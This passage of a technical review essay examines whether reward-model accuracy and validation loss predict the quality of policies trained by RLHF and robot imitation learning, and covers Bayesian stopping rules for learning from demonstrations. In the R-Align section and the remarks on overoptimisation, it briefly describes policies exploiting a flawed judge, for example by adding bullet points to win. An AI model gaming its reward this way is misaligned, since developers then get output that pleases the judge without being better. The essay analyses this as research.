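Benchmarks for individual users' preferences are less well tested. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses that are both of high general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. No reward model chose the right response more than 75.94% of the time in any of three subject areas. Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, which seems too strong, because about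 a quarter of random orderings of six reward models would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher. They point out that each accuracy figure rests on roughly 1,000 comparisons, which makes the scores precise but doesn't increase the number of reward models behind the correlation.

### Two judges with nearly equal scores

Some newer reward models write an assessment of two responses before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a policy with PPO, with a reward of +1 when the judge preferred the policy's response to another model's and −1 otherwise.

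The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but the average score on those tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B. An engineer could not have told which judge to avoid from the judges' benchmark scores or the reward curves.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to right verdicts reached for wrong reasons. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is kind and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points gives the right verdict, and an accuracy test counts it as correct. But a policy trained by that judge can win by adding bullet points to anything. They call this spurious correctness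 and measure it as

spurious correctness = right verdicts whose reasons fail to match the reference reasons / all right verdicts

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

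They also trained their own judges. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were correct lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. Policies trained with the first judge averaged 59.4 on the outside tests, compared with 61.7 for those trained with the second.

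A stricter score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The published results for the other six judges give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for accuracy on the three benchmarks, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still correlates more strongly, but six judges are too few to establish by how much. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training, so spurious correctness may not be the only reason for the collapse.

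The reference reasons are also open to doubt, because a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both wrote them and decided whether each judge's reasons matched. For HelpSteer3, it summarised comments from human raters. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the correct verdict and had to work out a justification, which may differ from people's actual reasons for preferring that response. A judge with a different but equally good reason would then count as spuriously correct. Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest rates of spurious correctness of all the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect of a model compared with its own reasons.

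There is some evidence on the other side. GPT-5 in thinking mode, from a different developer, also had low rates (3.4% to 11.7%), so the measure isn't just measuring resemblance to Gemini. People also checked 53 of the matching decisions, and Gemini's decisions agreed closely with theirs, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false matches) of 0.90. But all 53 came from one judge on HelpSteer3, and the people checked whether the reasons matched the reference, not whether the reference was right.

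### A perfectly accurate reward that teaches slowly

*R-Align* shows a case where accuracy fails to distinguish two reward models. A more accurate reward model can also produce a worse language model. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models performed best after training with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them.

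Suppose a policy gives only two responses to a prompt, A with probability p and B otherwise. Training shifts probability from B to A at a speed proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

With p at 0.5, a reward model that scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.1 gives a speed of 0.2. Another that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 gives a speed of 0.005, which is 40 times slower. Both rank the responses correctly, so both are 100% accurate.

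Razin and colleagues measure the difference by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. In the example, it is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would remove this difference, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance after this rescaling if it uses most of its range on responses the policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish, and scores the rest almost equally.

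They prove that the time the average reward needs to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the learned reward as well as the true one, so low variance can also flatten a curve. An engineer could mistake the flat curve for convergence when the policy has barely begun to learn. Scoring several responses to each prompt before training would reveal the low variance and take little compute.

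In the extreme case, reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen if the inaccurate model gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else. It can't happen with best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

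To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on its labels, each using a different mix of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five learned rewards alongside the true reward and its squeezed version.

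| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because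 the researchers included a perfectly accurate reward that they had designed to raise the true reward slowly.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall because of overoptimisation. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in the true reward.

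Which of those four reward models worked best also depended on the policy being trained. The variance of a reward model's scores depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model may separate one policy's responses well and give another's nearly equal scores. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't account for this. This dependence might also partly explain the poor results that Malik and colleagues got from mismatched reward models, though they did not test that.

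### Mistakes that help

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort mistakes in the reward by their effect on training. In the simplest version of their model, each response gets a push of

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training tends to make a response more common if it scores above the average. An error in the reward model's score is usually *benign* if the response still scores below the average, because training discourages that response anyway. For example, if a terrible answer should score −1 but gets −0.8 when the average is 0, little changes.

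A mistake about a very rare response is also benign if training is short enough. The proof covers a fixed amount of training, and how rare the response must be depends exponentially on that amount. A mistake that is harmless in a short run can therefore ruin the policy in a long one, as in the earlier example where one answer in 1,000 cited an invented study.

A reward model's most familiar *harmful* mistake is scoring a bad response above the best one. Giving a bad response a middling score can also be harmful if the policy produces that response often, because training may get stuck on it.

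A *beneficial* mistake is to give a low score to a response that is decent but not the best. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a decent one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy rarely writes the best response and often writes the decent one:

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Mistaken reward | Push under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
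| Best | 1% | 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Decent | 30% | 0.8 | 0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| All others | 69% | −1 | −0.386 | −1 | −0.014 |

Under the true reward, the decent response gets a push about 26 times as large as the best one's. It soon takes up almost all of the probability, and the average reward levels off near 0.8. The best response has by then become even rarer, and its advantage over the average is only 0.2. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best response is rare enough initially, training can stay stuck for an arbitrarily long time. Under the mistaken reward, only the best response gets a positive push, so the policy moves straight towards it. That reward would score worse on an accuracy test, because it fails to rank the decent response above the bad ones.

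Something similar happens with rewards that a program can check. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. In some cases, though, the model learned quickly from partial rewards when all-or-nothing rewards failed.

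For RLHF, they used the theory to adjust the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse response below the policy's average, since training is then unlikely to encourage that response. Calculating this measure requires sampling responses from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

They tested the new measure by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest score on it usually lost less of the achievable gain. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to responses the policy rarely writes did not consistently help.

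Shang and colleagues suggest that the predictions remain weak because rankings reveal only part of the true reward, and because benchmarks leave out many of the prompts and responses that matter in a particular training run. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

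## Does validation loss pick out the imitation policy that works?

Robot imitation is a cleaner test than reward modelling because success is easy to count, for example by checking whether a ball ended up in a basket. Studies of reward models have to judge the finished policy by another reward model, a benchmark or people's votes, and each of these can be wrong. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the robot's camera and joint-sensor readings. It learns no reward function, so the ambiguity of rewards doesn't arise. If low error on held-out demonstrations can't identify a good policy here, there is little reason to trust a similar signal where success is harder to define.

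### How small errors compound

The demonstrator's actions determine which states appear in the held-out data, but the robot's own actions determine which states it meets when it runs. Suppose a cloned car makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations the instructor met. A mistake takes it somewhere the instructor never went, such as half a metre towards the kerb, and every action after that is wrong. Over a held-out drive of 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 1. When the car drives itself, it avoids any mistake only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time, and the expected number of wrong steps is

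(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the held-out figure to 2 but triples the other to 114.

Many policies can do better than this worst case by steering back to familiar states. How well they do so depends on their actions in states that the held-out data don't contain. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared policies that predict an action in one pass with policies that refine it over several. Both kinds had the same validation loss, but the refining policies did better on tasks that need high precision. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to more plausible actions in unfamiliar states. One remedy, DAgger, is to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches, but the expert must stay available during training.

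Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much worse a policy performs when it is chosen by validation loss. They ran each saved checkpoint 50 times in simulation. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and the last checkpoint each had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. Luck probably doesn't explain the larger gaps, but it may explain some of the smaller ones, because the best of 30 or 40 checkpoints, each tested only 50 times, will usually look better than it is.

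### A ball, a basket and 930 attempts

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tests this on a low-cost arm that picks up a green ball from between two red ones and drops it in a basket. The study covers four types of policy. ACT predicts a block of actions directly, Diffusion Policy produces actions by removing noise from random numbers, and SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained models that Cowling fine-tuned for the task. Cowling trained each type on between 12 and 200 demonstrations and held out another 25.

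Cowling scored 82 checkpoints by action error, the average difference between the joint positions a policy outputs and those the demonstrator commanded, then ran the checkpoints on the real arm for 930 attempts. In this table, a negative rank correlation means that lower error goes with more success. The third column gives the correlation expected if success depended only on the number of demonstrations.

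| Policy | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among policies trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed recordings | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlation for ACT is less impressive when compared with the next column. More demonstrations both reduce the error and raise the success rate, so the error gives an engineer little information beyond the amount of training data, which they already know.

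None of the correlations in the last column differs detectably from zero. This is weak evidence by itself, because most checkpoints had only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. But some differences between random seeds were too large to be explained by chance. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their action errors differed by about 1%.

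Comparing different types of policy by their error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to do worse. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. This is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on the next 24 steps and ACT on the next 100, and errors grow with distance into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both were scored over 50 steps. Their errors were similar, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%.

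Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 96% of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy's. A held-out set of demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. The most similar frames are at the start of a recording, before the demonstrator moves. The correct prediction there is to stay still, so a policy that never starts scores well on those frames.

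Cowling then cut these idle frames from the training recordings. In four matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 34 of 70 attempts, up from 2 of 40, while its validation scores got slightly worse. (The held-out recordings were trimmed too, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.) Lighting also contributed, because the room was dimmer than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, the policies trained on untrimmed recordings started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

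SmolVLA's action error was more informative among attempts in which the arm had started, where its correlation with success was −0.81. However, that figure also spans all five dataset sizes, so the number of demonstrations could account for much of the correlation.

### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

ACT's loss measures error in the actions, so its loss and action error agree. Diffusion Policy instead trains a network to remove random noise added to demonstrated actions, at every level from slight to total. To choose an action, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a closely related method.

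Suppose that in some situation the training demonstrations moved a joint to 40° or 50°, and the held-out demonstrator moved it to 46°. The validation software adds slight noise, giving 47°, and checks how well the network recovers 46° from it.

| | Network's repair of 47° | Squared error | Action produced from pure noise | Action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 47° | 1 | 38° | 8° |
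| Late in training | 50° | 16 | 50° | 4° |

The early network leaves the slightly noisy action unchanged, which is nearly right. The late network has memorised the training actions and pulls everything towards them, so it corrects the noisy action less accurately. But the action it produces from scratch is a sensible, demonstrated one, and is closer to 46° than the early network's. The numbers are invented, but Cowling proposes this mechanism, based on other research in which diffusion policies trained on small datasets behaved much like lookup tables.

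In Cowling's runs, the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every dataset size, then rose to two to five times that value. Meanwhile, action error stayed roughly level in runs with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% in those with 200. Early stopping based on the loss would have ended all these runs a tenth of the way through.

Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the arm, so stopping early may have done no harm. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, also tested earlier checkpoints, using a simulated arm that moves a chess king from one named square to another. They fine-tuned π0.5 and gave each model 1,000 attempts. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and had more than doubled by the end of training. Over the same period, success rose from zero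 to 10%, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have selected a policy that never succeeded.

Action error fell throughout training, but it was no help in choosing between models. After about 79,000 updates it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. A grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the king, and an average over the whole movement is a poor measure of error at the grasp.

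Even someone who compares checkpoints by success rate could easily discard the run that would have ended best if the learning rate is still high. With 10,000 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded 29% of the time. Kripner and Straka continued its training for the last tenth of the planned updates while lowering the learning rate to zero, and its success rate rose to 60%. Keeping the learning rate constant over the same updates gave 49%.

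### Errors at the wrong moment

Averaging treats an error in mid-air the same as an error during a grasp. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) show how much this matters by adding either slight noise to a trained policy throughout the task or stronger noise only at critical moments, such as when the robot aligned a lid with its box. Both raised the average squared error by about 2.5%, but the slight noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the stronger noise lowered it by 40.

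Their alternative scores each step between 0 and 1. A step scores 1 if its deviation is no larger than the usual differences between successful demonstrations in similar states. The scores are multiplied together step by step, and the running product is averaged over the task. If one step in five scores 0.2 and the rest score 1, the plain average is 0.84 wherever the bad step falls. The averaged running product is also 0.84 if the bad step comes last, but 0.36 if it comes second. Earlier mistakes lower the score more because the robot would probably be off course for everything that follows.

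Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, instead have a vision-language model mark the critical parts of each demonstration and measure error only there. They also align the predicted actions with how the robot would execute them. Across 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. The policy with the lowest error on the new measure was also the most successful, while the one with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often.

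Ordinary error did perfectly rank five checkpoints from different stages of training in that study. But across five policies trained on different amounts of data, its correlation with success was +0.90, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. Cowling, by contrast, found that error and success both improved with more data. On a real robot arm, even the improved measure became less reliable when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. A policy can then score badly for failing to copy the style of the person who recorded the validation demonstrations.

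The task matters at least as much as the measure. Kim and colleagues trained policies on eight simulated tasks with ten random seeds each, and ran every checkpoint 200 times. With signs as in the table above, the correlation between validation loss and success was between −0.77 and −0.97 on six of the tasks, but +0.40 on making coffee and +0.89 on sorting cans. A researcher would have concluded that validation loss is an excellent guide from drawer cleaning alone, and the opposite from can sorting alone.

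Cowling recommends action error over loss for policies of this kind, but here action error did worse, with an average correlation of +0.22 compared with −0.52 for the loss. Cowling's study and the chess study each cover a single task on the same model of arm, and Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once. The two studies show that these failures happen, but not how common they are. The running-product score did better than either measure, with an average correlation of 0.83 in the right direction, but that result depended partly on settings tuned for each task. Across all the sources of validation data that Kim and colleagues tried, sharing one group of settings across tasks lowered the average from 0.80 to 0.69.

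### Choosing settings without a reward

Researchers commonly choose the hyperparameters of an imitation method (settings such as the learning rate and network size) by picking the ones that earn the most true reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who had that reward could train on it. The practice continues in *SynIL* (2026), an imitation method for imperfect demonstrations, which has a setting that its developers tuned by hand for the highest correlation with the true reward.

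Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks to find a way of selecting agents without using the reward. For each candidate measure, they repeatedly drew 25 configurations at random, chose the one that scored best, and checked how much true reward that agent earned. The best measure was the distance between the states the agent visited and those the demonstrator visited. When they used it to choose both the algorithm and the settings, the selected agents earned about as much on average as the demonstrator.

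Choosing agents by action error worked less well, although in some cases it still yielded agents with at least 75% of the demonstrator's return. Hussenot and colleagues expected this, because action error doesn't measure where the agent's actions lead. The distance between visited states reflects where they lead, but measuring it requires running the agent, which is easy in a simulator and much harder on a real robot arm. Using held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference to either measure.

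The return under the agent's own learned reward was usually a worse guide than action error. In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing during training, so scores from different runs or different times aren't comparable. Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, had more success with a reward for reaching states from which the agent could get to one of the demonstrator's states in a single step. This reward correlated well enough with the true reward to replace it in choosing checkpoints. One likely reason is that the environment, not the current policy, determines whether one state can follow another, so the network trained to predict this has a fixed target. They tested the reward on six simulated tasks. It would presumably be a poor guide where a good policy should leave the demonstrator's path, because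 it rewards staying near that path.

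## Can a learner compute when it has seen enough?

A policy can stop changing long before it performs well, even when error on held-out demonstrations is low. A more direct stopping rule would estimate the policy's regret, meaning how much true reward it might be losing, and end the teaching once that amount is small. Regret is hard to estimate because it depends on the true reward. Arora and colleagues had a rule of this kind for their patrol robot, but it required the guards' true policy.

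Bayesian IRL offers a way round this. The learner can compute its regret under many rewards sampled from the posterior and check that it is low under nearly all of them. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown turn this idea into a stopping rule. They assume the usual noisy expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. After each new demonstration, the learner goes through four steps:

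1. It draws a set of reward functions, say 100, from the posterior by MCMC.
2. It finds the best policy for the most probable reward. This is the policy the robot would use if the teaching ended now.
3. For each sampled reward, it computes how much this policy would lose if that reward were the true one.
4. It sorts the 100 losses and compares one near the top of the list with a limit that the user has chosen.

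The loss in step 3 is a normalised regret:

normalised regret = (best policy's return − robot's return) / (best policy's return − random policy's return)

All three returns use the same sampled reward. Suppose that under one sample the best driving policy earns 10, the car's policy earns 9 and random driving earns 2. The normalised regret is then (10 − 9)/(10 − 2) = 1/8, or 12.5%. Without the division, multiplying a reward by 10 would multiply the regret by 10, so a user could not choose a sensible limit.

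### Why the 99th smallest of 100

Step 4 uses value at risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value at risk is the level that regret has a 95% chance of staying at or below. With 100 samples, the natural estimate is the 95th smallest regret, but it is too low about 62% of the time because it depends on which 100 rewards the sampler happened to draw.

Trinh and colleagues therefore go further up the list. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true value at risk, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The 99th smallest regret is too low only if at least 99 of the 100 samples fall below the true value, which has probability

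100 × 0.95⁹⁹ × 0.05 + 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.031 + 0.006 = 0.037

The 99th smallest is therefore high enough 96.3% of the time. The 98th would be high enough only 88% of the time, so the 99th is the first to give 95% confidence. Their algorithm uses a quicker approximation that gives the same answer:

95 + 1.645 × √(100 × 0.95 × 0.05) − 0.5 = 98.08, rounded up to 99

Suppose the 95th smallest regret is 0.18, the 99th is 0.28 and the largest is 0.60. A user who accepts a normalised regret of 0.3 can stop teaching. A user who wants 0.2 has to give another demonstration because the 99th smallest is above 0.2, even though the 95th is below it. The largest regret doesn't affect either decision, so a single improbable reward under which the car drives badly doesn't prolong the teaching.

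This calculation treats the samples as independent, which MCMC samples usually aren't. If 100 correlated samples carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, even the largest sampled regret would reach the 95th percentile only about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stuck sampler is worse, because it may miss the rewards under which the policy does badly. The R-hat and effective sample size checks are therefore still necessary.

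### Comparison with two simpler rules

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two others. The patience rule stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations in a row. The held-out rule sets aside some demonstrations, such as every fifth one, and stops when the policy chooses the demonstrated action in all of those.

The experiments used four simulated environments. A grid world and a looping road with traffic had a finite number of states. The other two, a lunar lander and a robot that must reach a goal smoothly without crossing lava, were continuous. The limits on normalised regret ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

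They scored each rule by how well it recognised a good policy:

F1 = correct stops / (correct stops + ½ × (wrong stops + missed stops))

A stop is wrong if the true regret was above the limit, and missed if the learner continued when the regret was already low enough. With 80 correct stops, 10 wrong ones and 10 missed ones, F1 is 80/90, or 0.89.

In the grid world and on the road, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every limit. This table shows how it compared with the other two rules:

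| | Against patience | Against held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Demonstrations, grid and road | Patience used fewer (median difference 12%) | Significantly fewer |
| Demonstrations, lander and lava | Significantly fewer | Significantly fewer |

The patience rule did badly because it measures whether the policy is stable, not how well it performs. Trinh and colleagues point out that a policy may stay the same because consecutive demonstrations contained similar information. In a separate test, they deliberately gave the learner redundant or uninformative demonstrations. Under the regret rule, the learner requested more because the posterior was still wide. A learner using a patience rule would tend to treat the same demonstrations as a sign of convergence.

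The held-out rule is about as reliable as the regret rule, but it wastes demonstrations. The learner can't train on the ones set aside, and it has to match every one of them exactly, even where a different action would be almost as good.

Sometimes the user already has a safe policy and only wants to know whether the new one is better. For this case, Trinh and colleagues compute the improvement over the old policy under each sampled reward and stop when a low quantile of these improvements exceeds the user's target. With targets of 20%, 40% and 60%, the F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00.

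### Human teachers and bad demonstrations

Eleven people then taught a simulated agent in the grid world and on the road, without knowing which stopping rule was in use. At the end of each round, they rated the learned policy from 1 to 5. The limit for the regret rule was 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Patience | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| States demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| States demonstrated, road | 25% | 69% | 60% |
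| Average rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, road | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The regret rule also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people choose informative examples, while the simulated teacher picked states at random. People's demonstrations were suboptimal 14% of the time in the grid and 8% of the time on the road.

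In a simulated test, the rule classified policies correctly more than 95% of the time until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Its rate of false alarms, in which it signaled success too early, stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The rule was therefore reasonably robust to bad demonstrations. However, the number of demonstrations the learner requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased, even though the rule made more errors.

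A limitation that matters more for real use is that the user study could not show what happens when people want something the agent cannot represent. Every reward in the study was a set of weights on features the agent already had. Participants received the weights in the grid, and on the road they wrote their own for lanes, collisions and patches of dirt.

### Millions of demonstrations, or six

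Abbeel and Ng's matching theorem also comes with a number of demonstrations that is sufficient. Trinh and colleagues computed it for a set of small grid worlds. A limit of 0.5 required 64,963 demonstrations and a limit of 0.1 required 1,624,056. Syed and Schapire's version required 2.25 times as many. The larger of Abbeel and Ng's figures follows from the formula given earlier, with four features, a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% chance of failure:

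2 × 4 / (0.1 × 0.05)² × log(2 × 4 / 0.05) = 320,000 × 5.075 = 1,624,056

By contrast, in 5-by-5 grids with four features, the Bayesian method's bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and it was a correct upper bound in almost every grid. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state, whereas Abbeel and Ng's formula counts whole trajectories.

The older bounds are so large partly because they allow for the most variable demonstrations possible. With a discount factor of 0.95, a feature's total can be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the bounds must hold even for a demonstrator whose totals swing between those extremes. The bounds also assume nothing about why the demonstrator chooses particular actions. The Bayesian learner assumes the demonstrator usually picks good actions, so a single turn of the wheel is evidence against every reward that favours going straight.

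The Bayesian rule needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes more. I think this is usually a good trade, since giving a robot a million demonstrations is impractical, but the two guarantees aren't interchangeable. Abbeel and Ng's bound holds even if the demonstrator's choices make no sense, because it guarantees only that the learner will match the demonstrator.

### Learning the whole set of rewards

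One can also ask how much data the learner needs to find every reward that fits. Such results usually take the form of a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), which means that the answer is within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to the feasible set. They count an estimated set as accurate if every reward in it is within ε of some reward in the true set, and vice versa. The learner can sample any state and action, and each sample reveals one outcome of the action and one choice by the expert. In the worst case, every method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

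H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5 billion, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of states almost quadruples it. Sampling everything equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer choice of samples can't improve the worst case by much.

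The guarantee can fail if the engineers restrict the form of the reward. Suppose the instructor chooses the bridge, which leads to clear roads 51% of the time, over the tunnel, which does so 50% of the time. If the reward depends only on where the car ends up, the instructor must prefer clear roads. But a learner that estimates the bridge's chance at 49% would conclude that the instructor prefers traffic jams. Metelli and colleagues use an example like this to show that an arbitrarily small error in the estimated odds can move the feasible set by a large, fixed amount. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on the action, because a tiny bonus for taking the bridge then explains the same choice.

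*Reward Compatibility* proves that learning the feasible set efficiently is impossible when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. It proposes the easier task of estimating how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. If the best policy would earn 10 and the expert earns 9, the shortfall is 1. For this task, the number of samples needed to learn the transition probabilities grows with d², where d is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states.

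*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that a learner with only a fixed set of recordings can't learn the feasible set unless the recordings cover every action in every state at every step. Recordings of a careful driving instructor will never meet this condition, because they contain no driving on the pavement.

### Asking for the right demonstration

A learner that can choose its demonstrations should need fewer. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy whose regret is at most ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. This is almost the condition that Trinh and colleagues test, but without the normalisation. Their learner asks for a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about its own mistakes. They prove that it will eventually succeed:

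- If no policy meets the goal yet, there is at least one state where the learner's chosen action has a probability of at least δ/S of being a serious mistake.
- A noisy expert acts differently in that state depending on whether the learner's action is right, so watching the expert there yields at least some minimum amount of information on average.
- The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain this minimum only a limited number of times.

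The expected number of demonstrations is therefore at most the initial uncertainty divided by the minimum gain. This bound is useless for deciding when to stop. For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a fairly reliable expert (β = 4) and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In the paper's experiments on a 10-by-10 grid, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the goal within 50 single-action demonstrations. The proof shows that the learner will eventually stop, and the posterior determines when.

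Choosing demonstrations by the wrong measure can prevent learning. Under one earlier rule, the learner requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule in a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can't leave. All actions in the jail are equally bad, so the expert picks among them at random. The learner therefore kept requesting demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing useful. Under a patience rule, that run would have counted as converged. Bajgar and colleagues' own methods found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions of this grid.

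Trinh and colleagues also let their learner ask for demonstrations from the state with the highest value at risk, which reduced the share of states it needed to see by about 13%.

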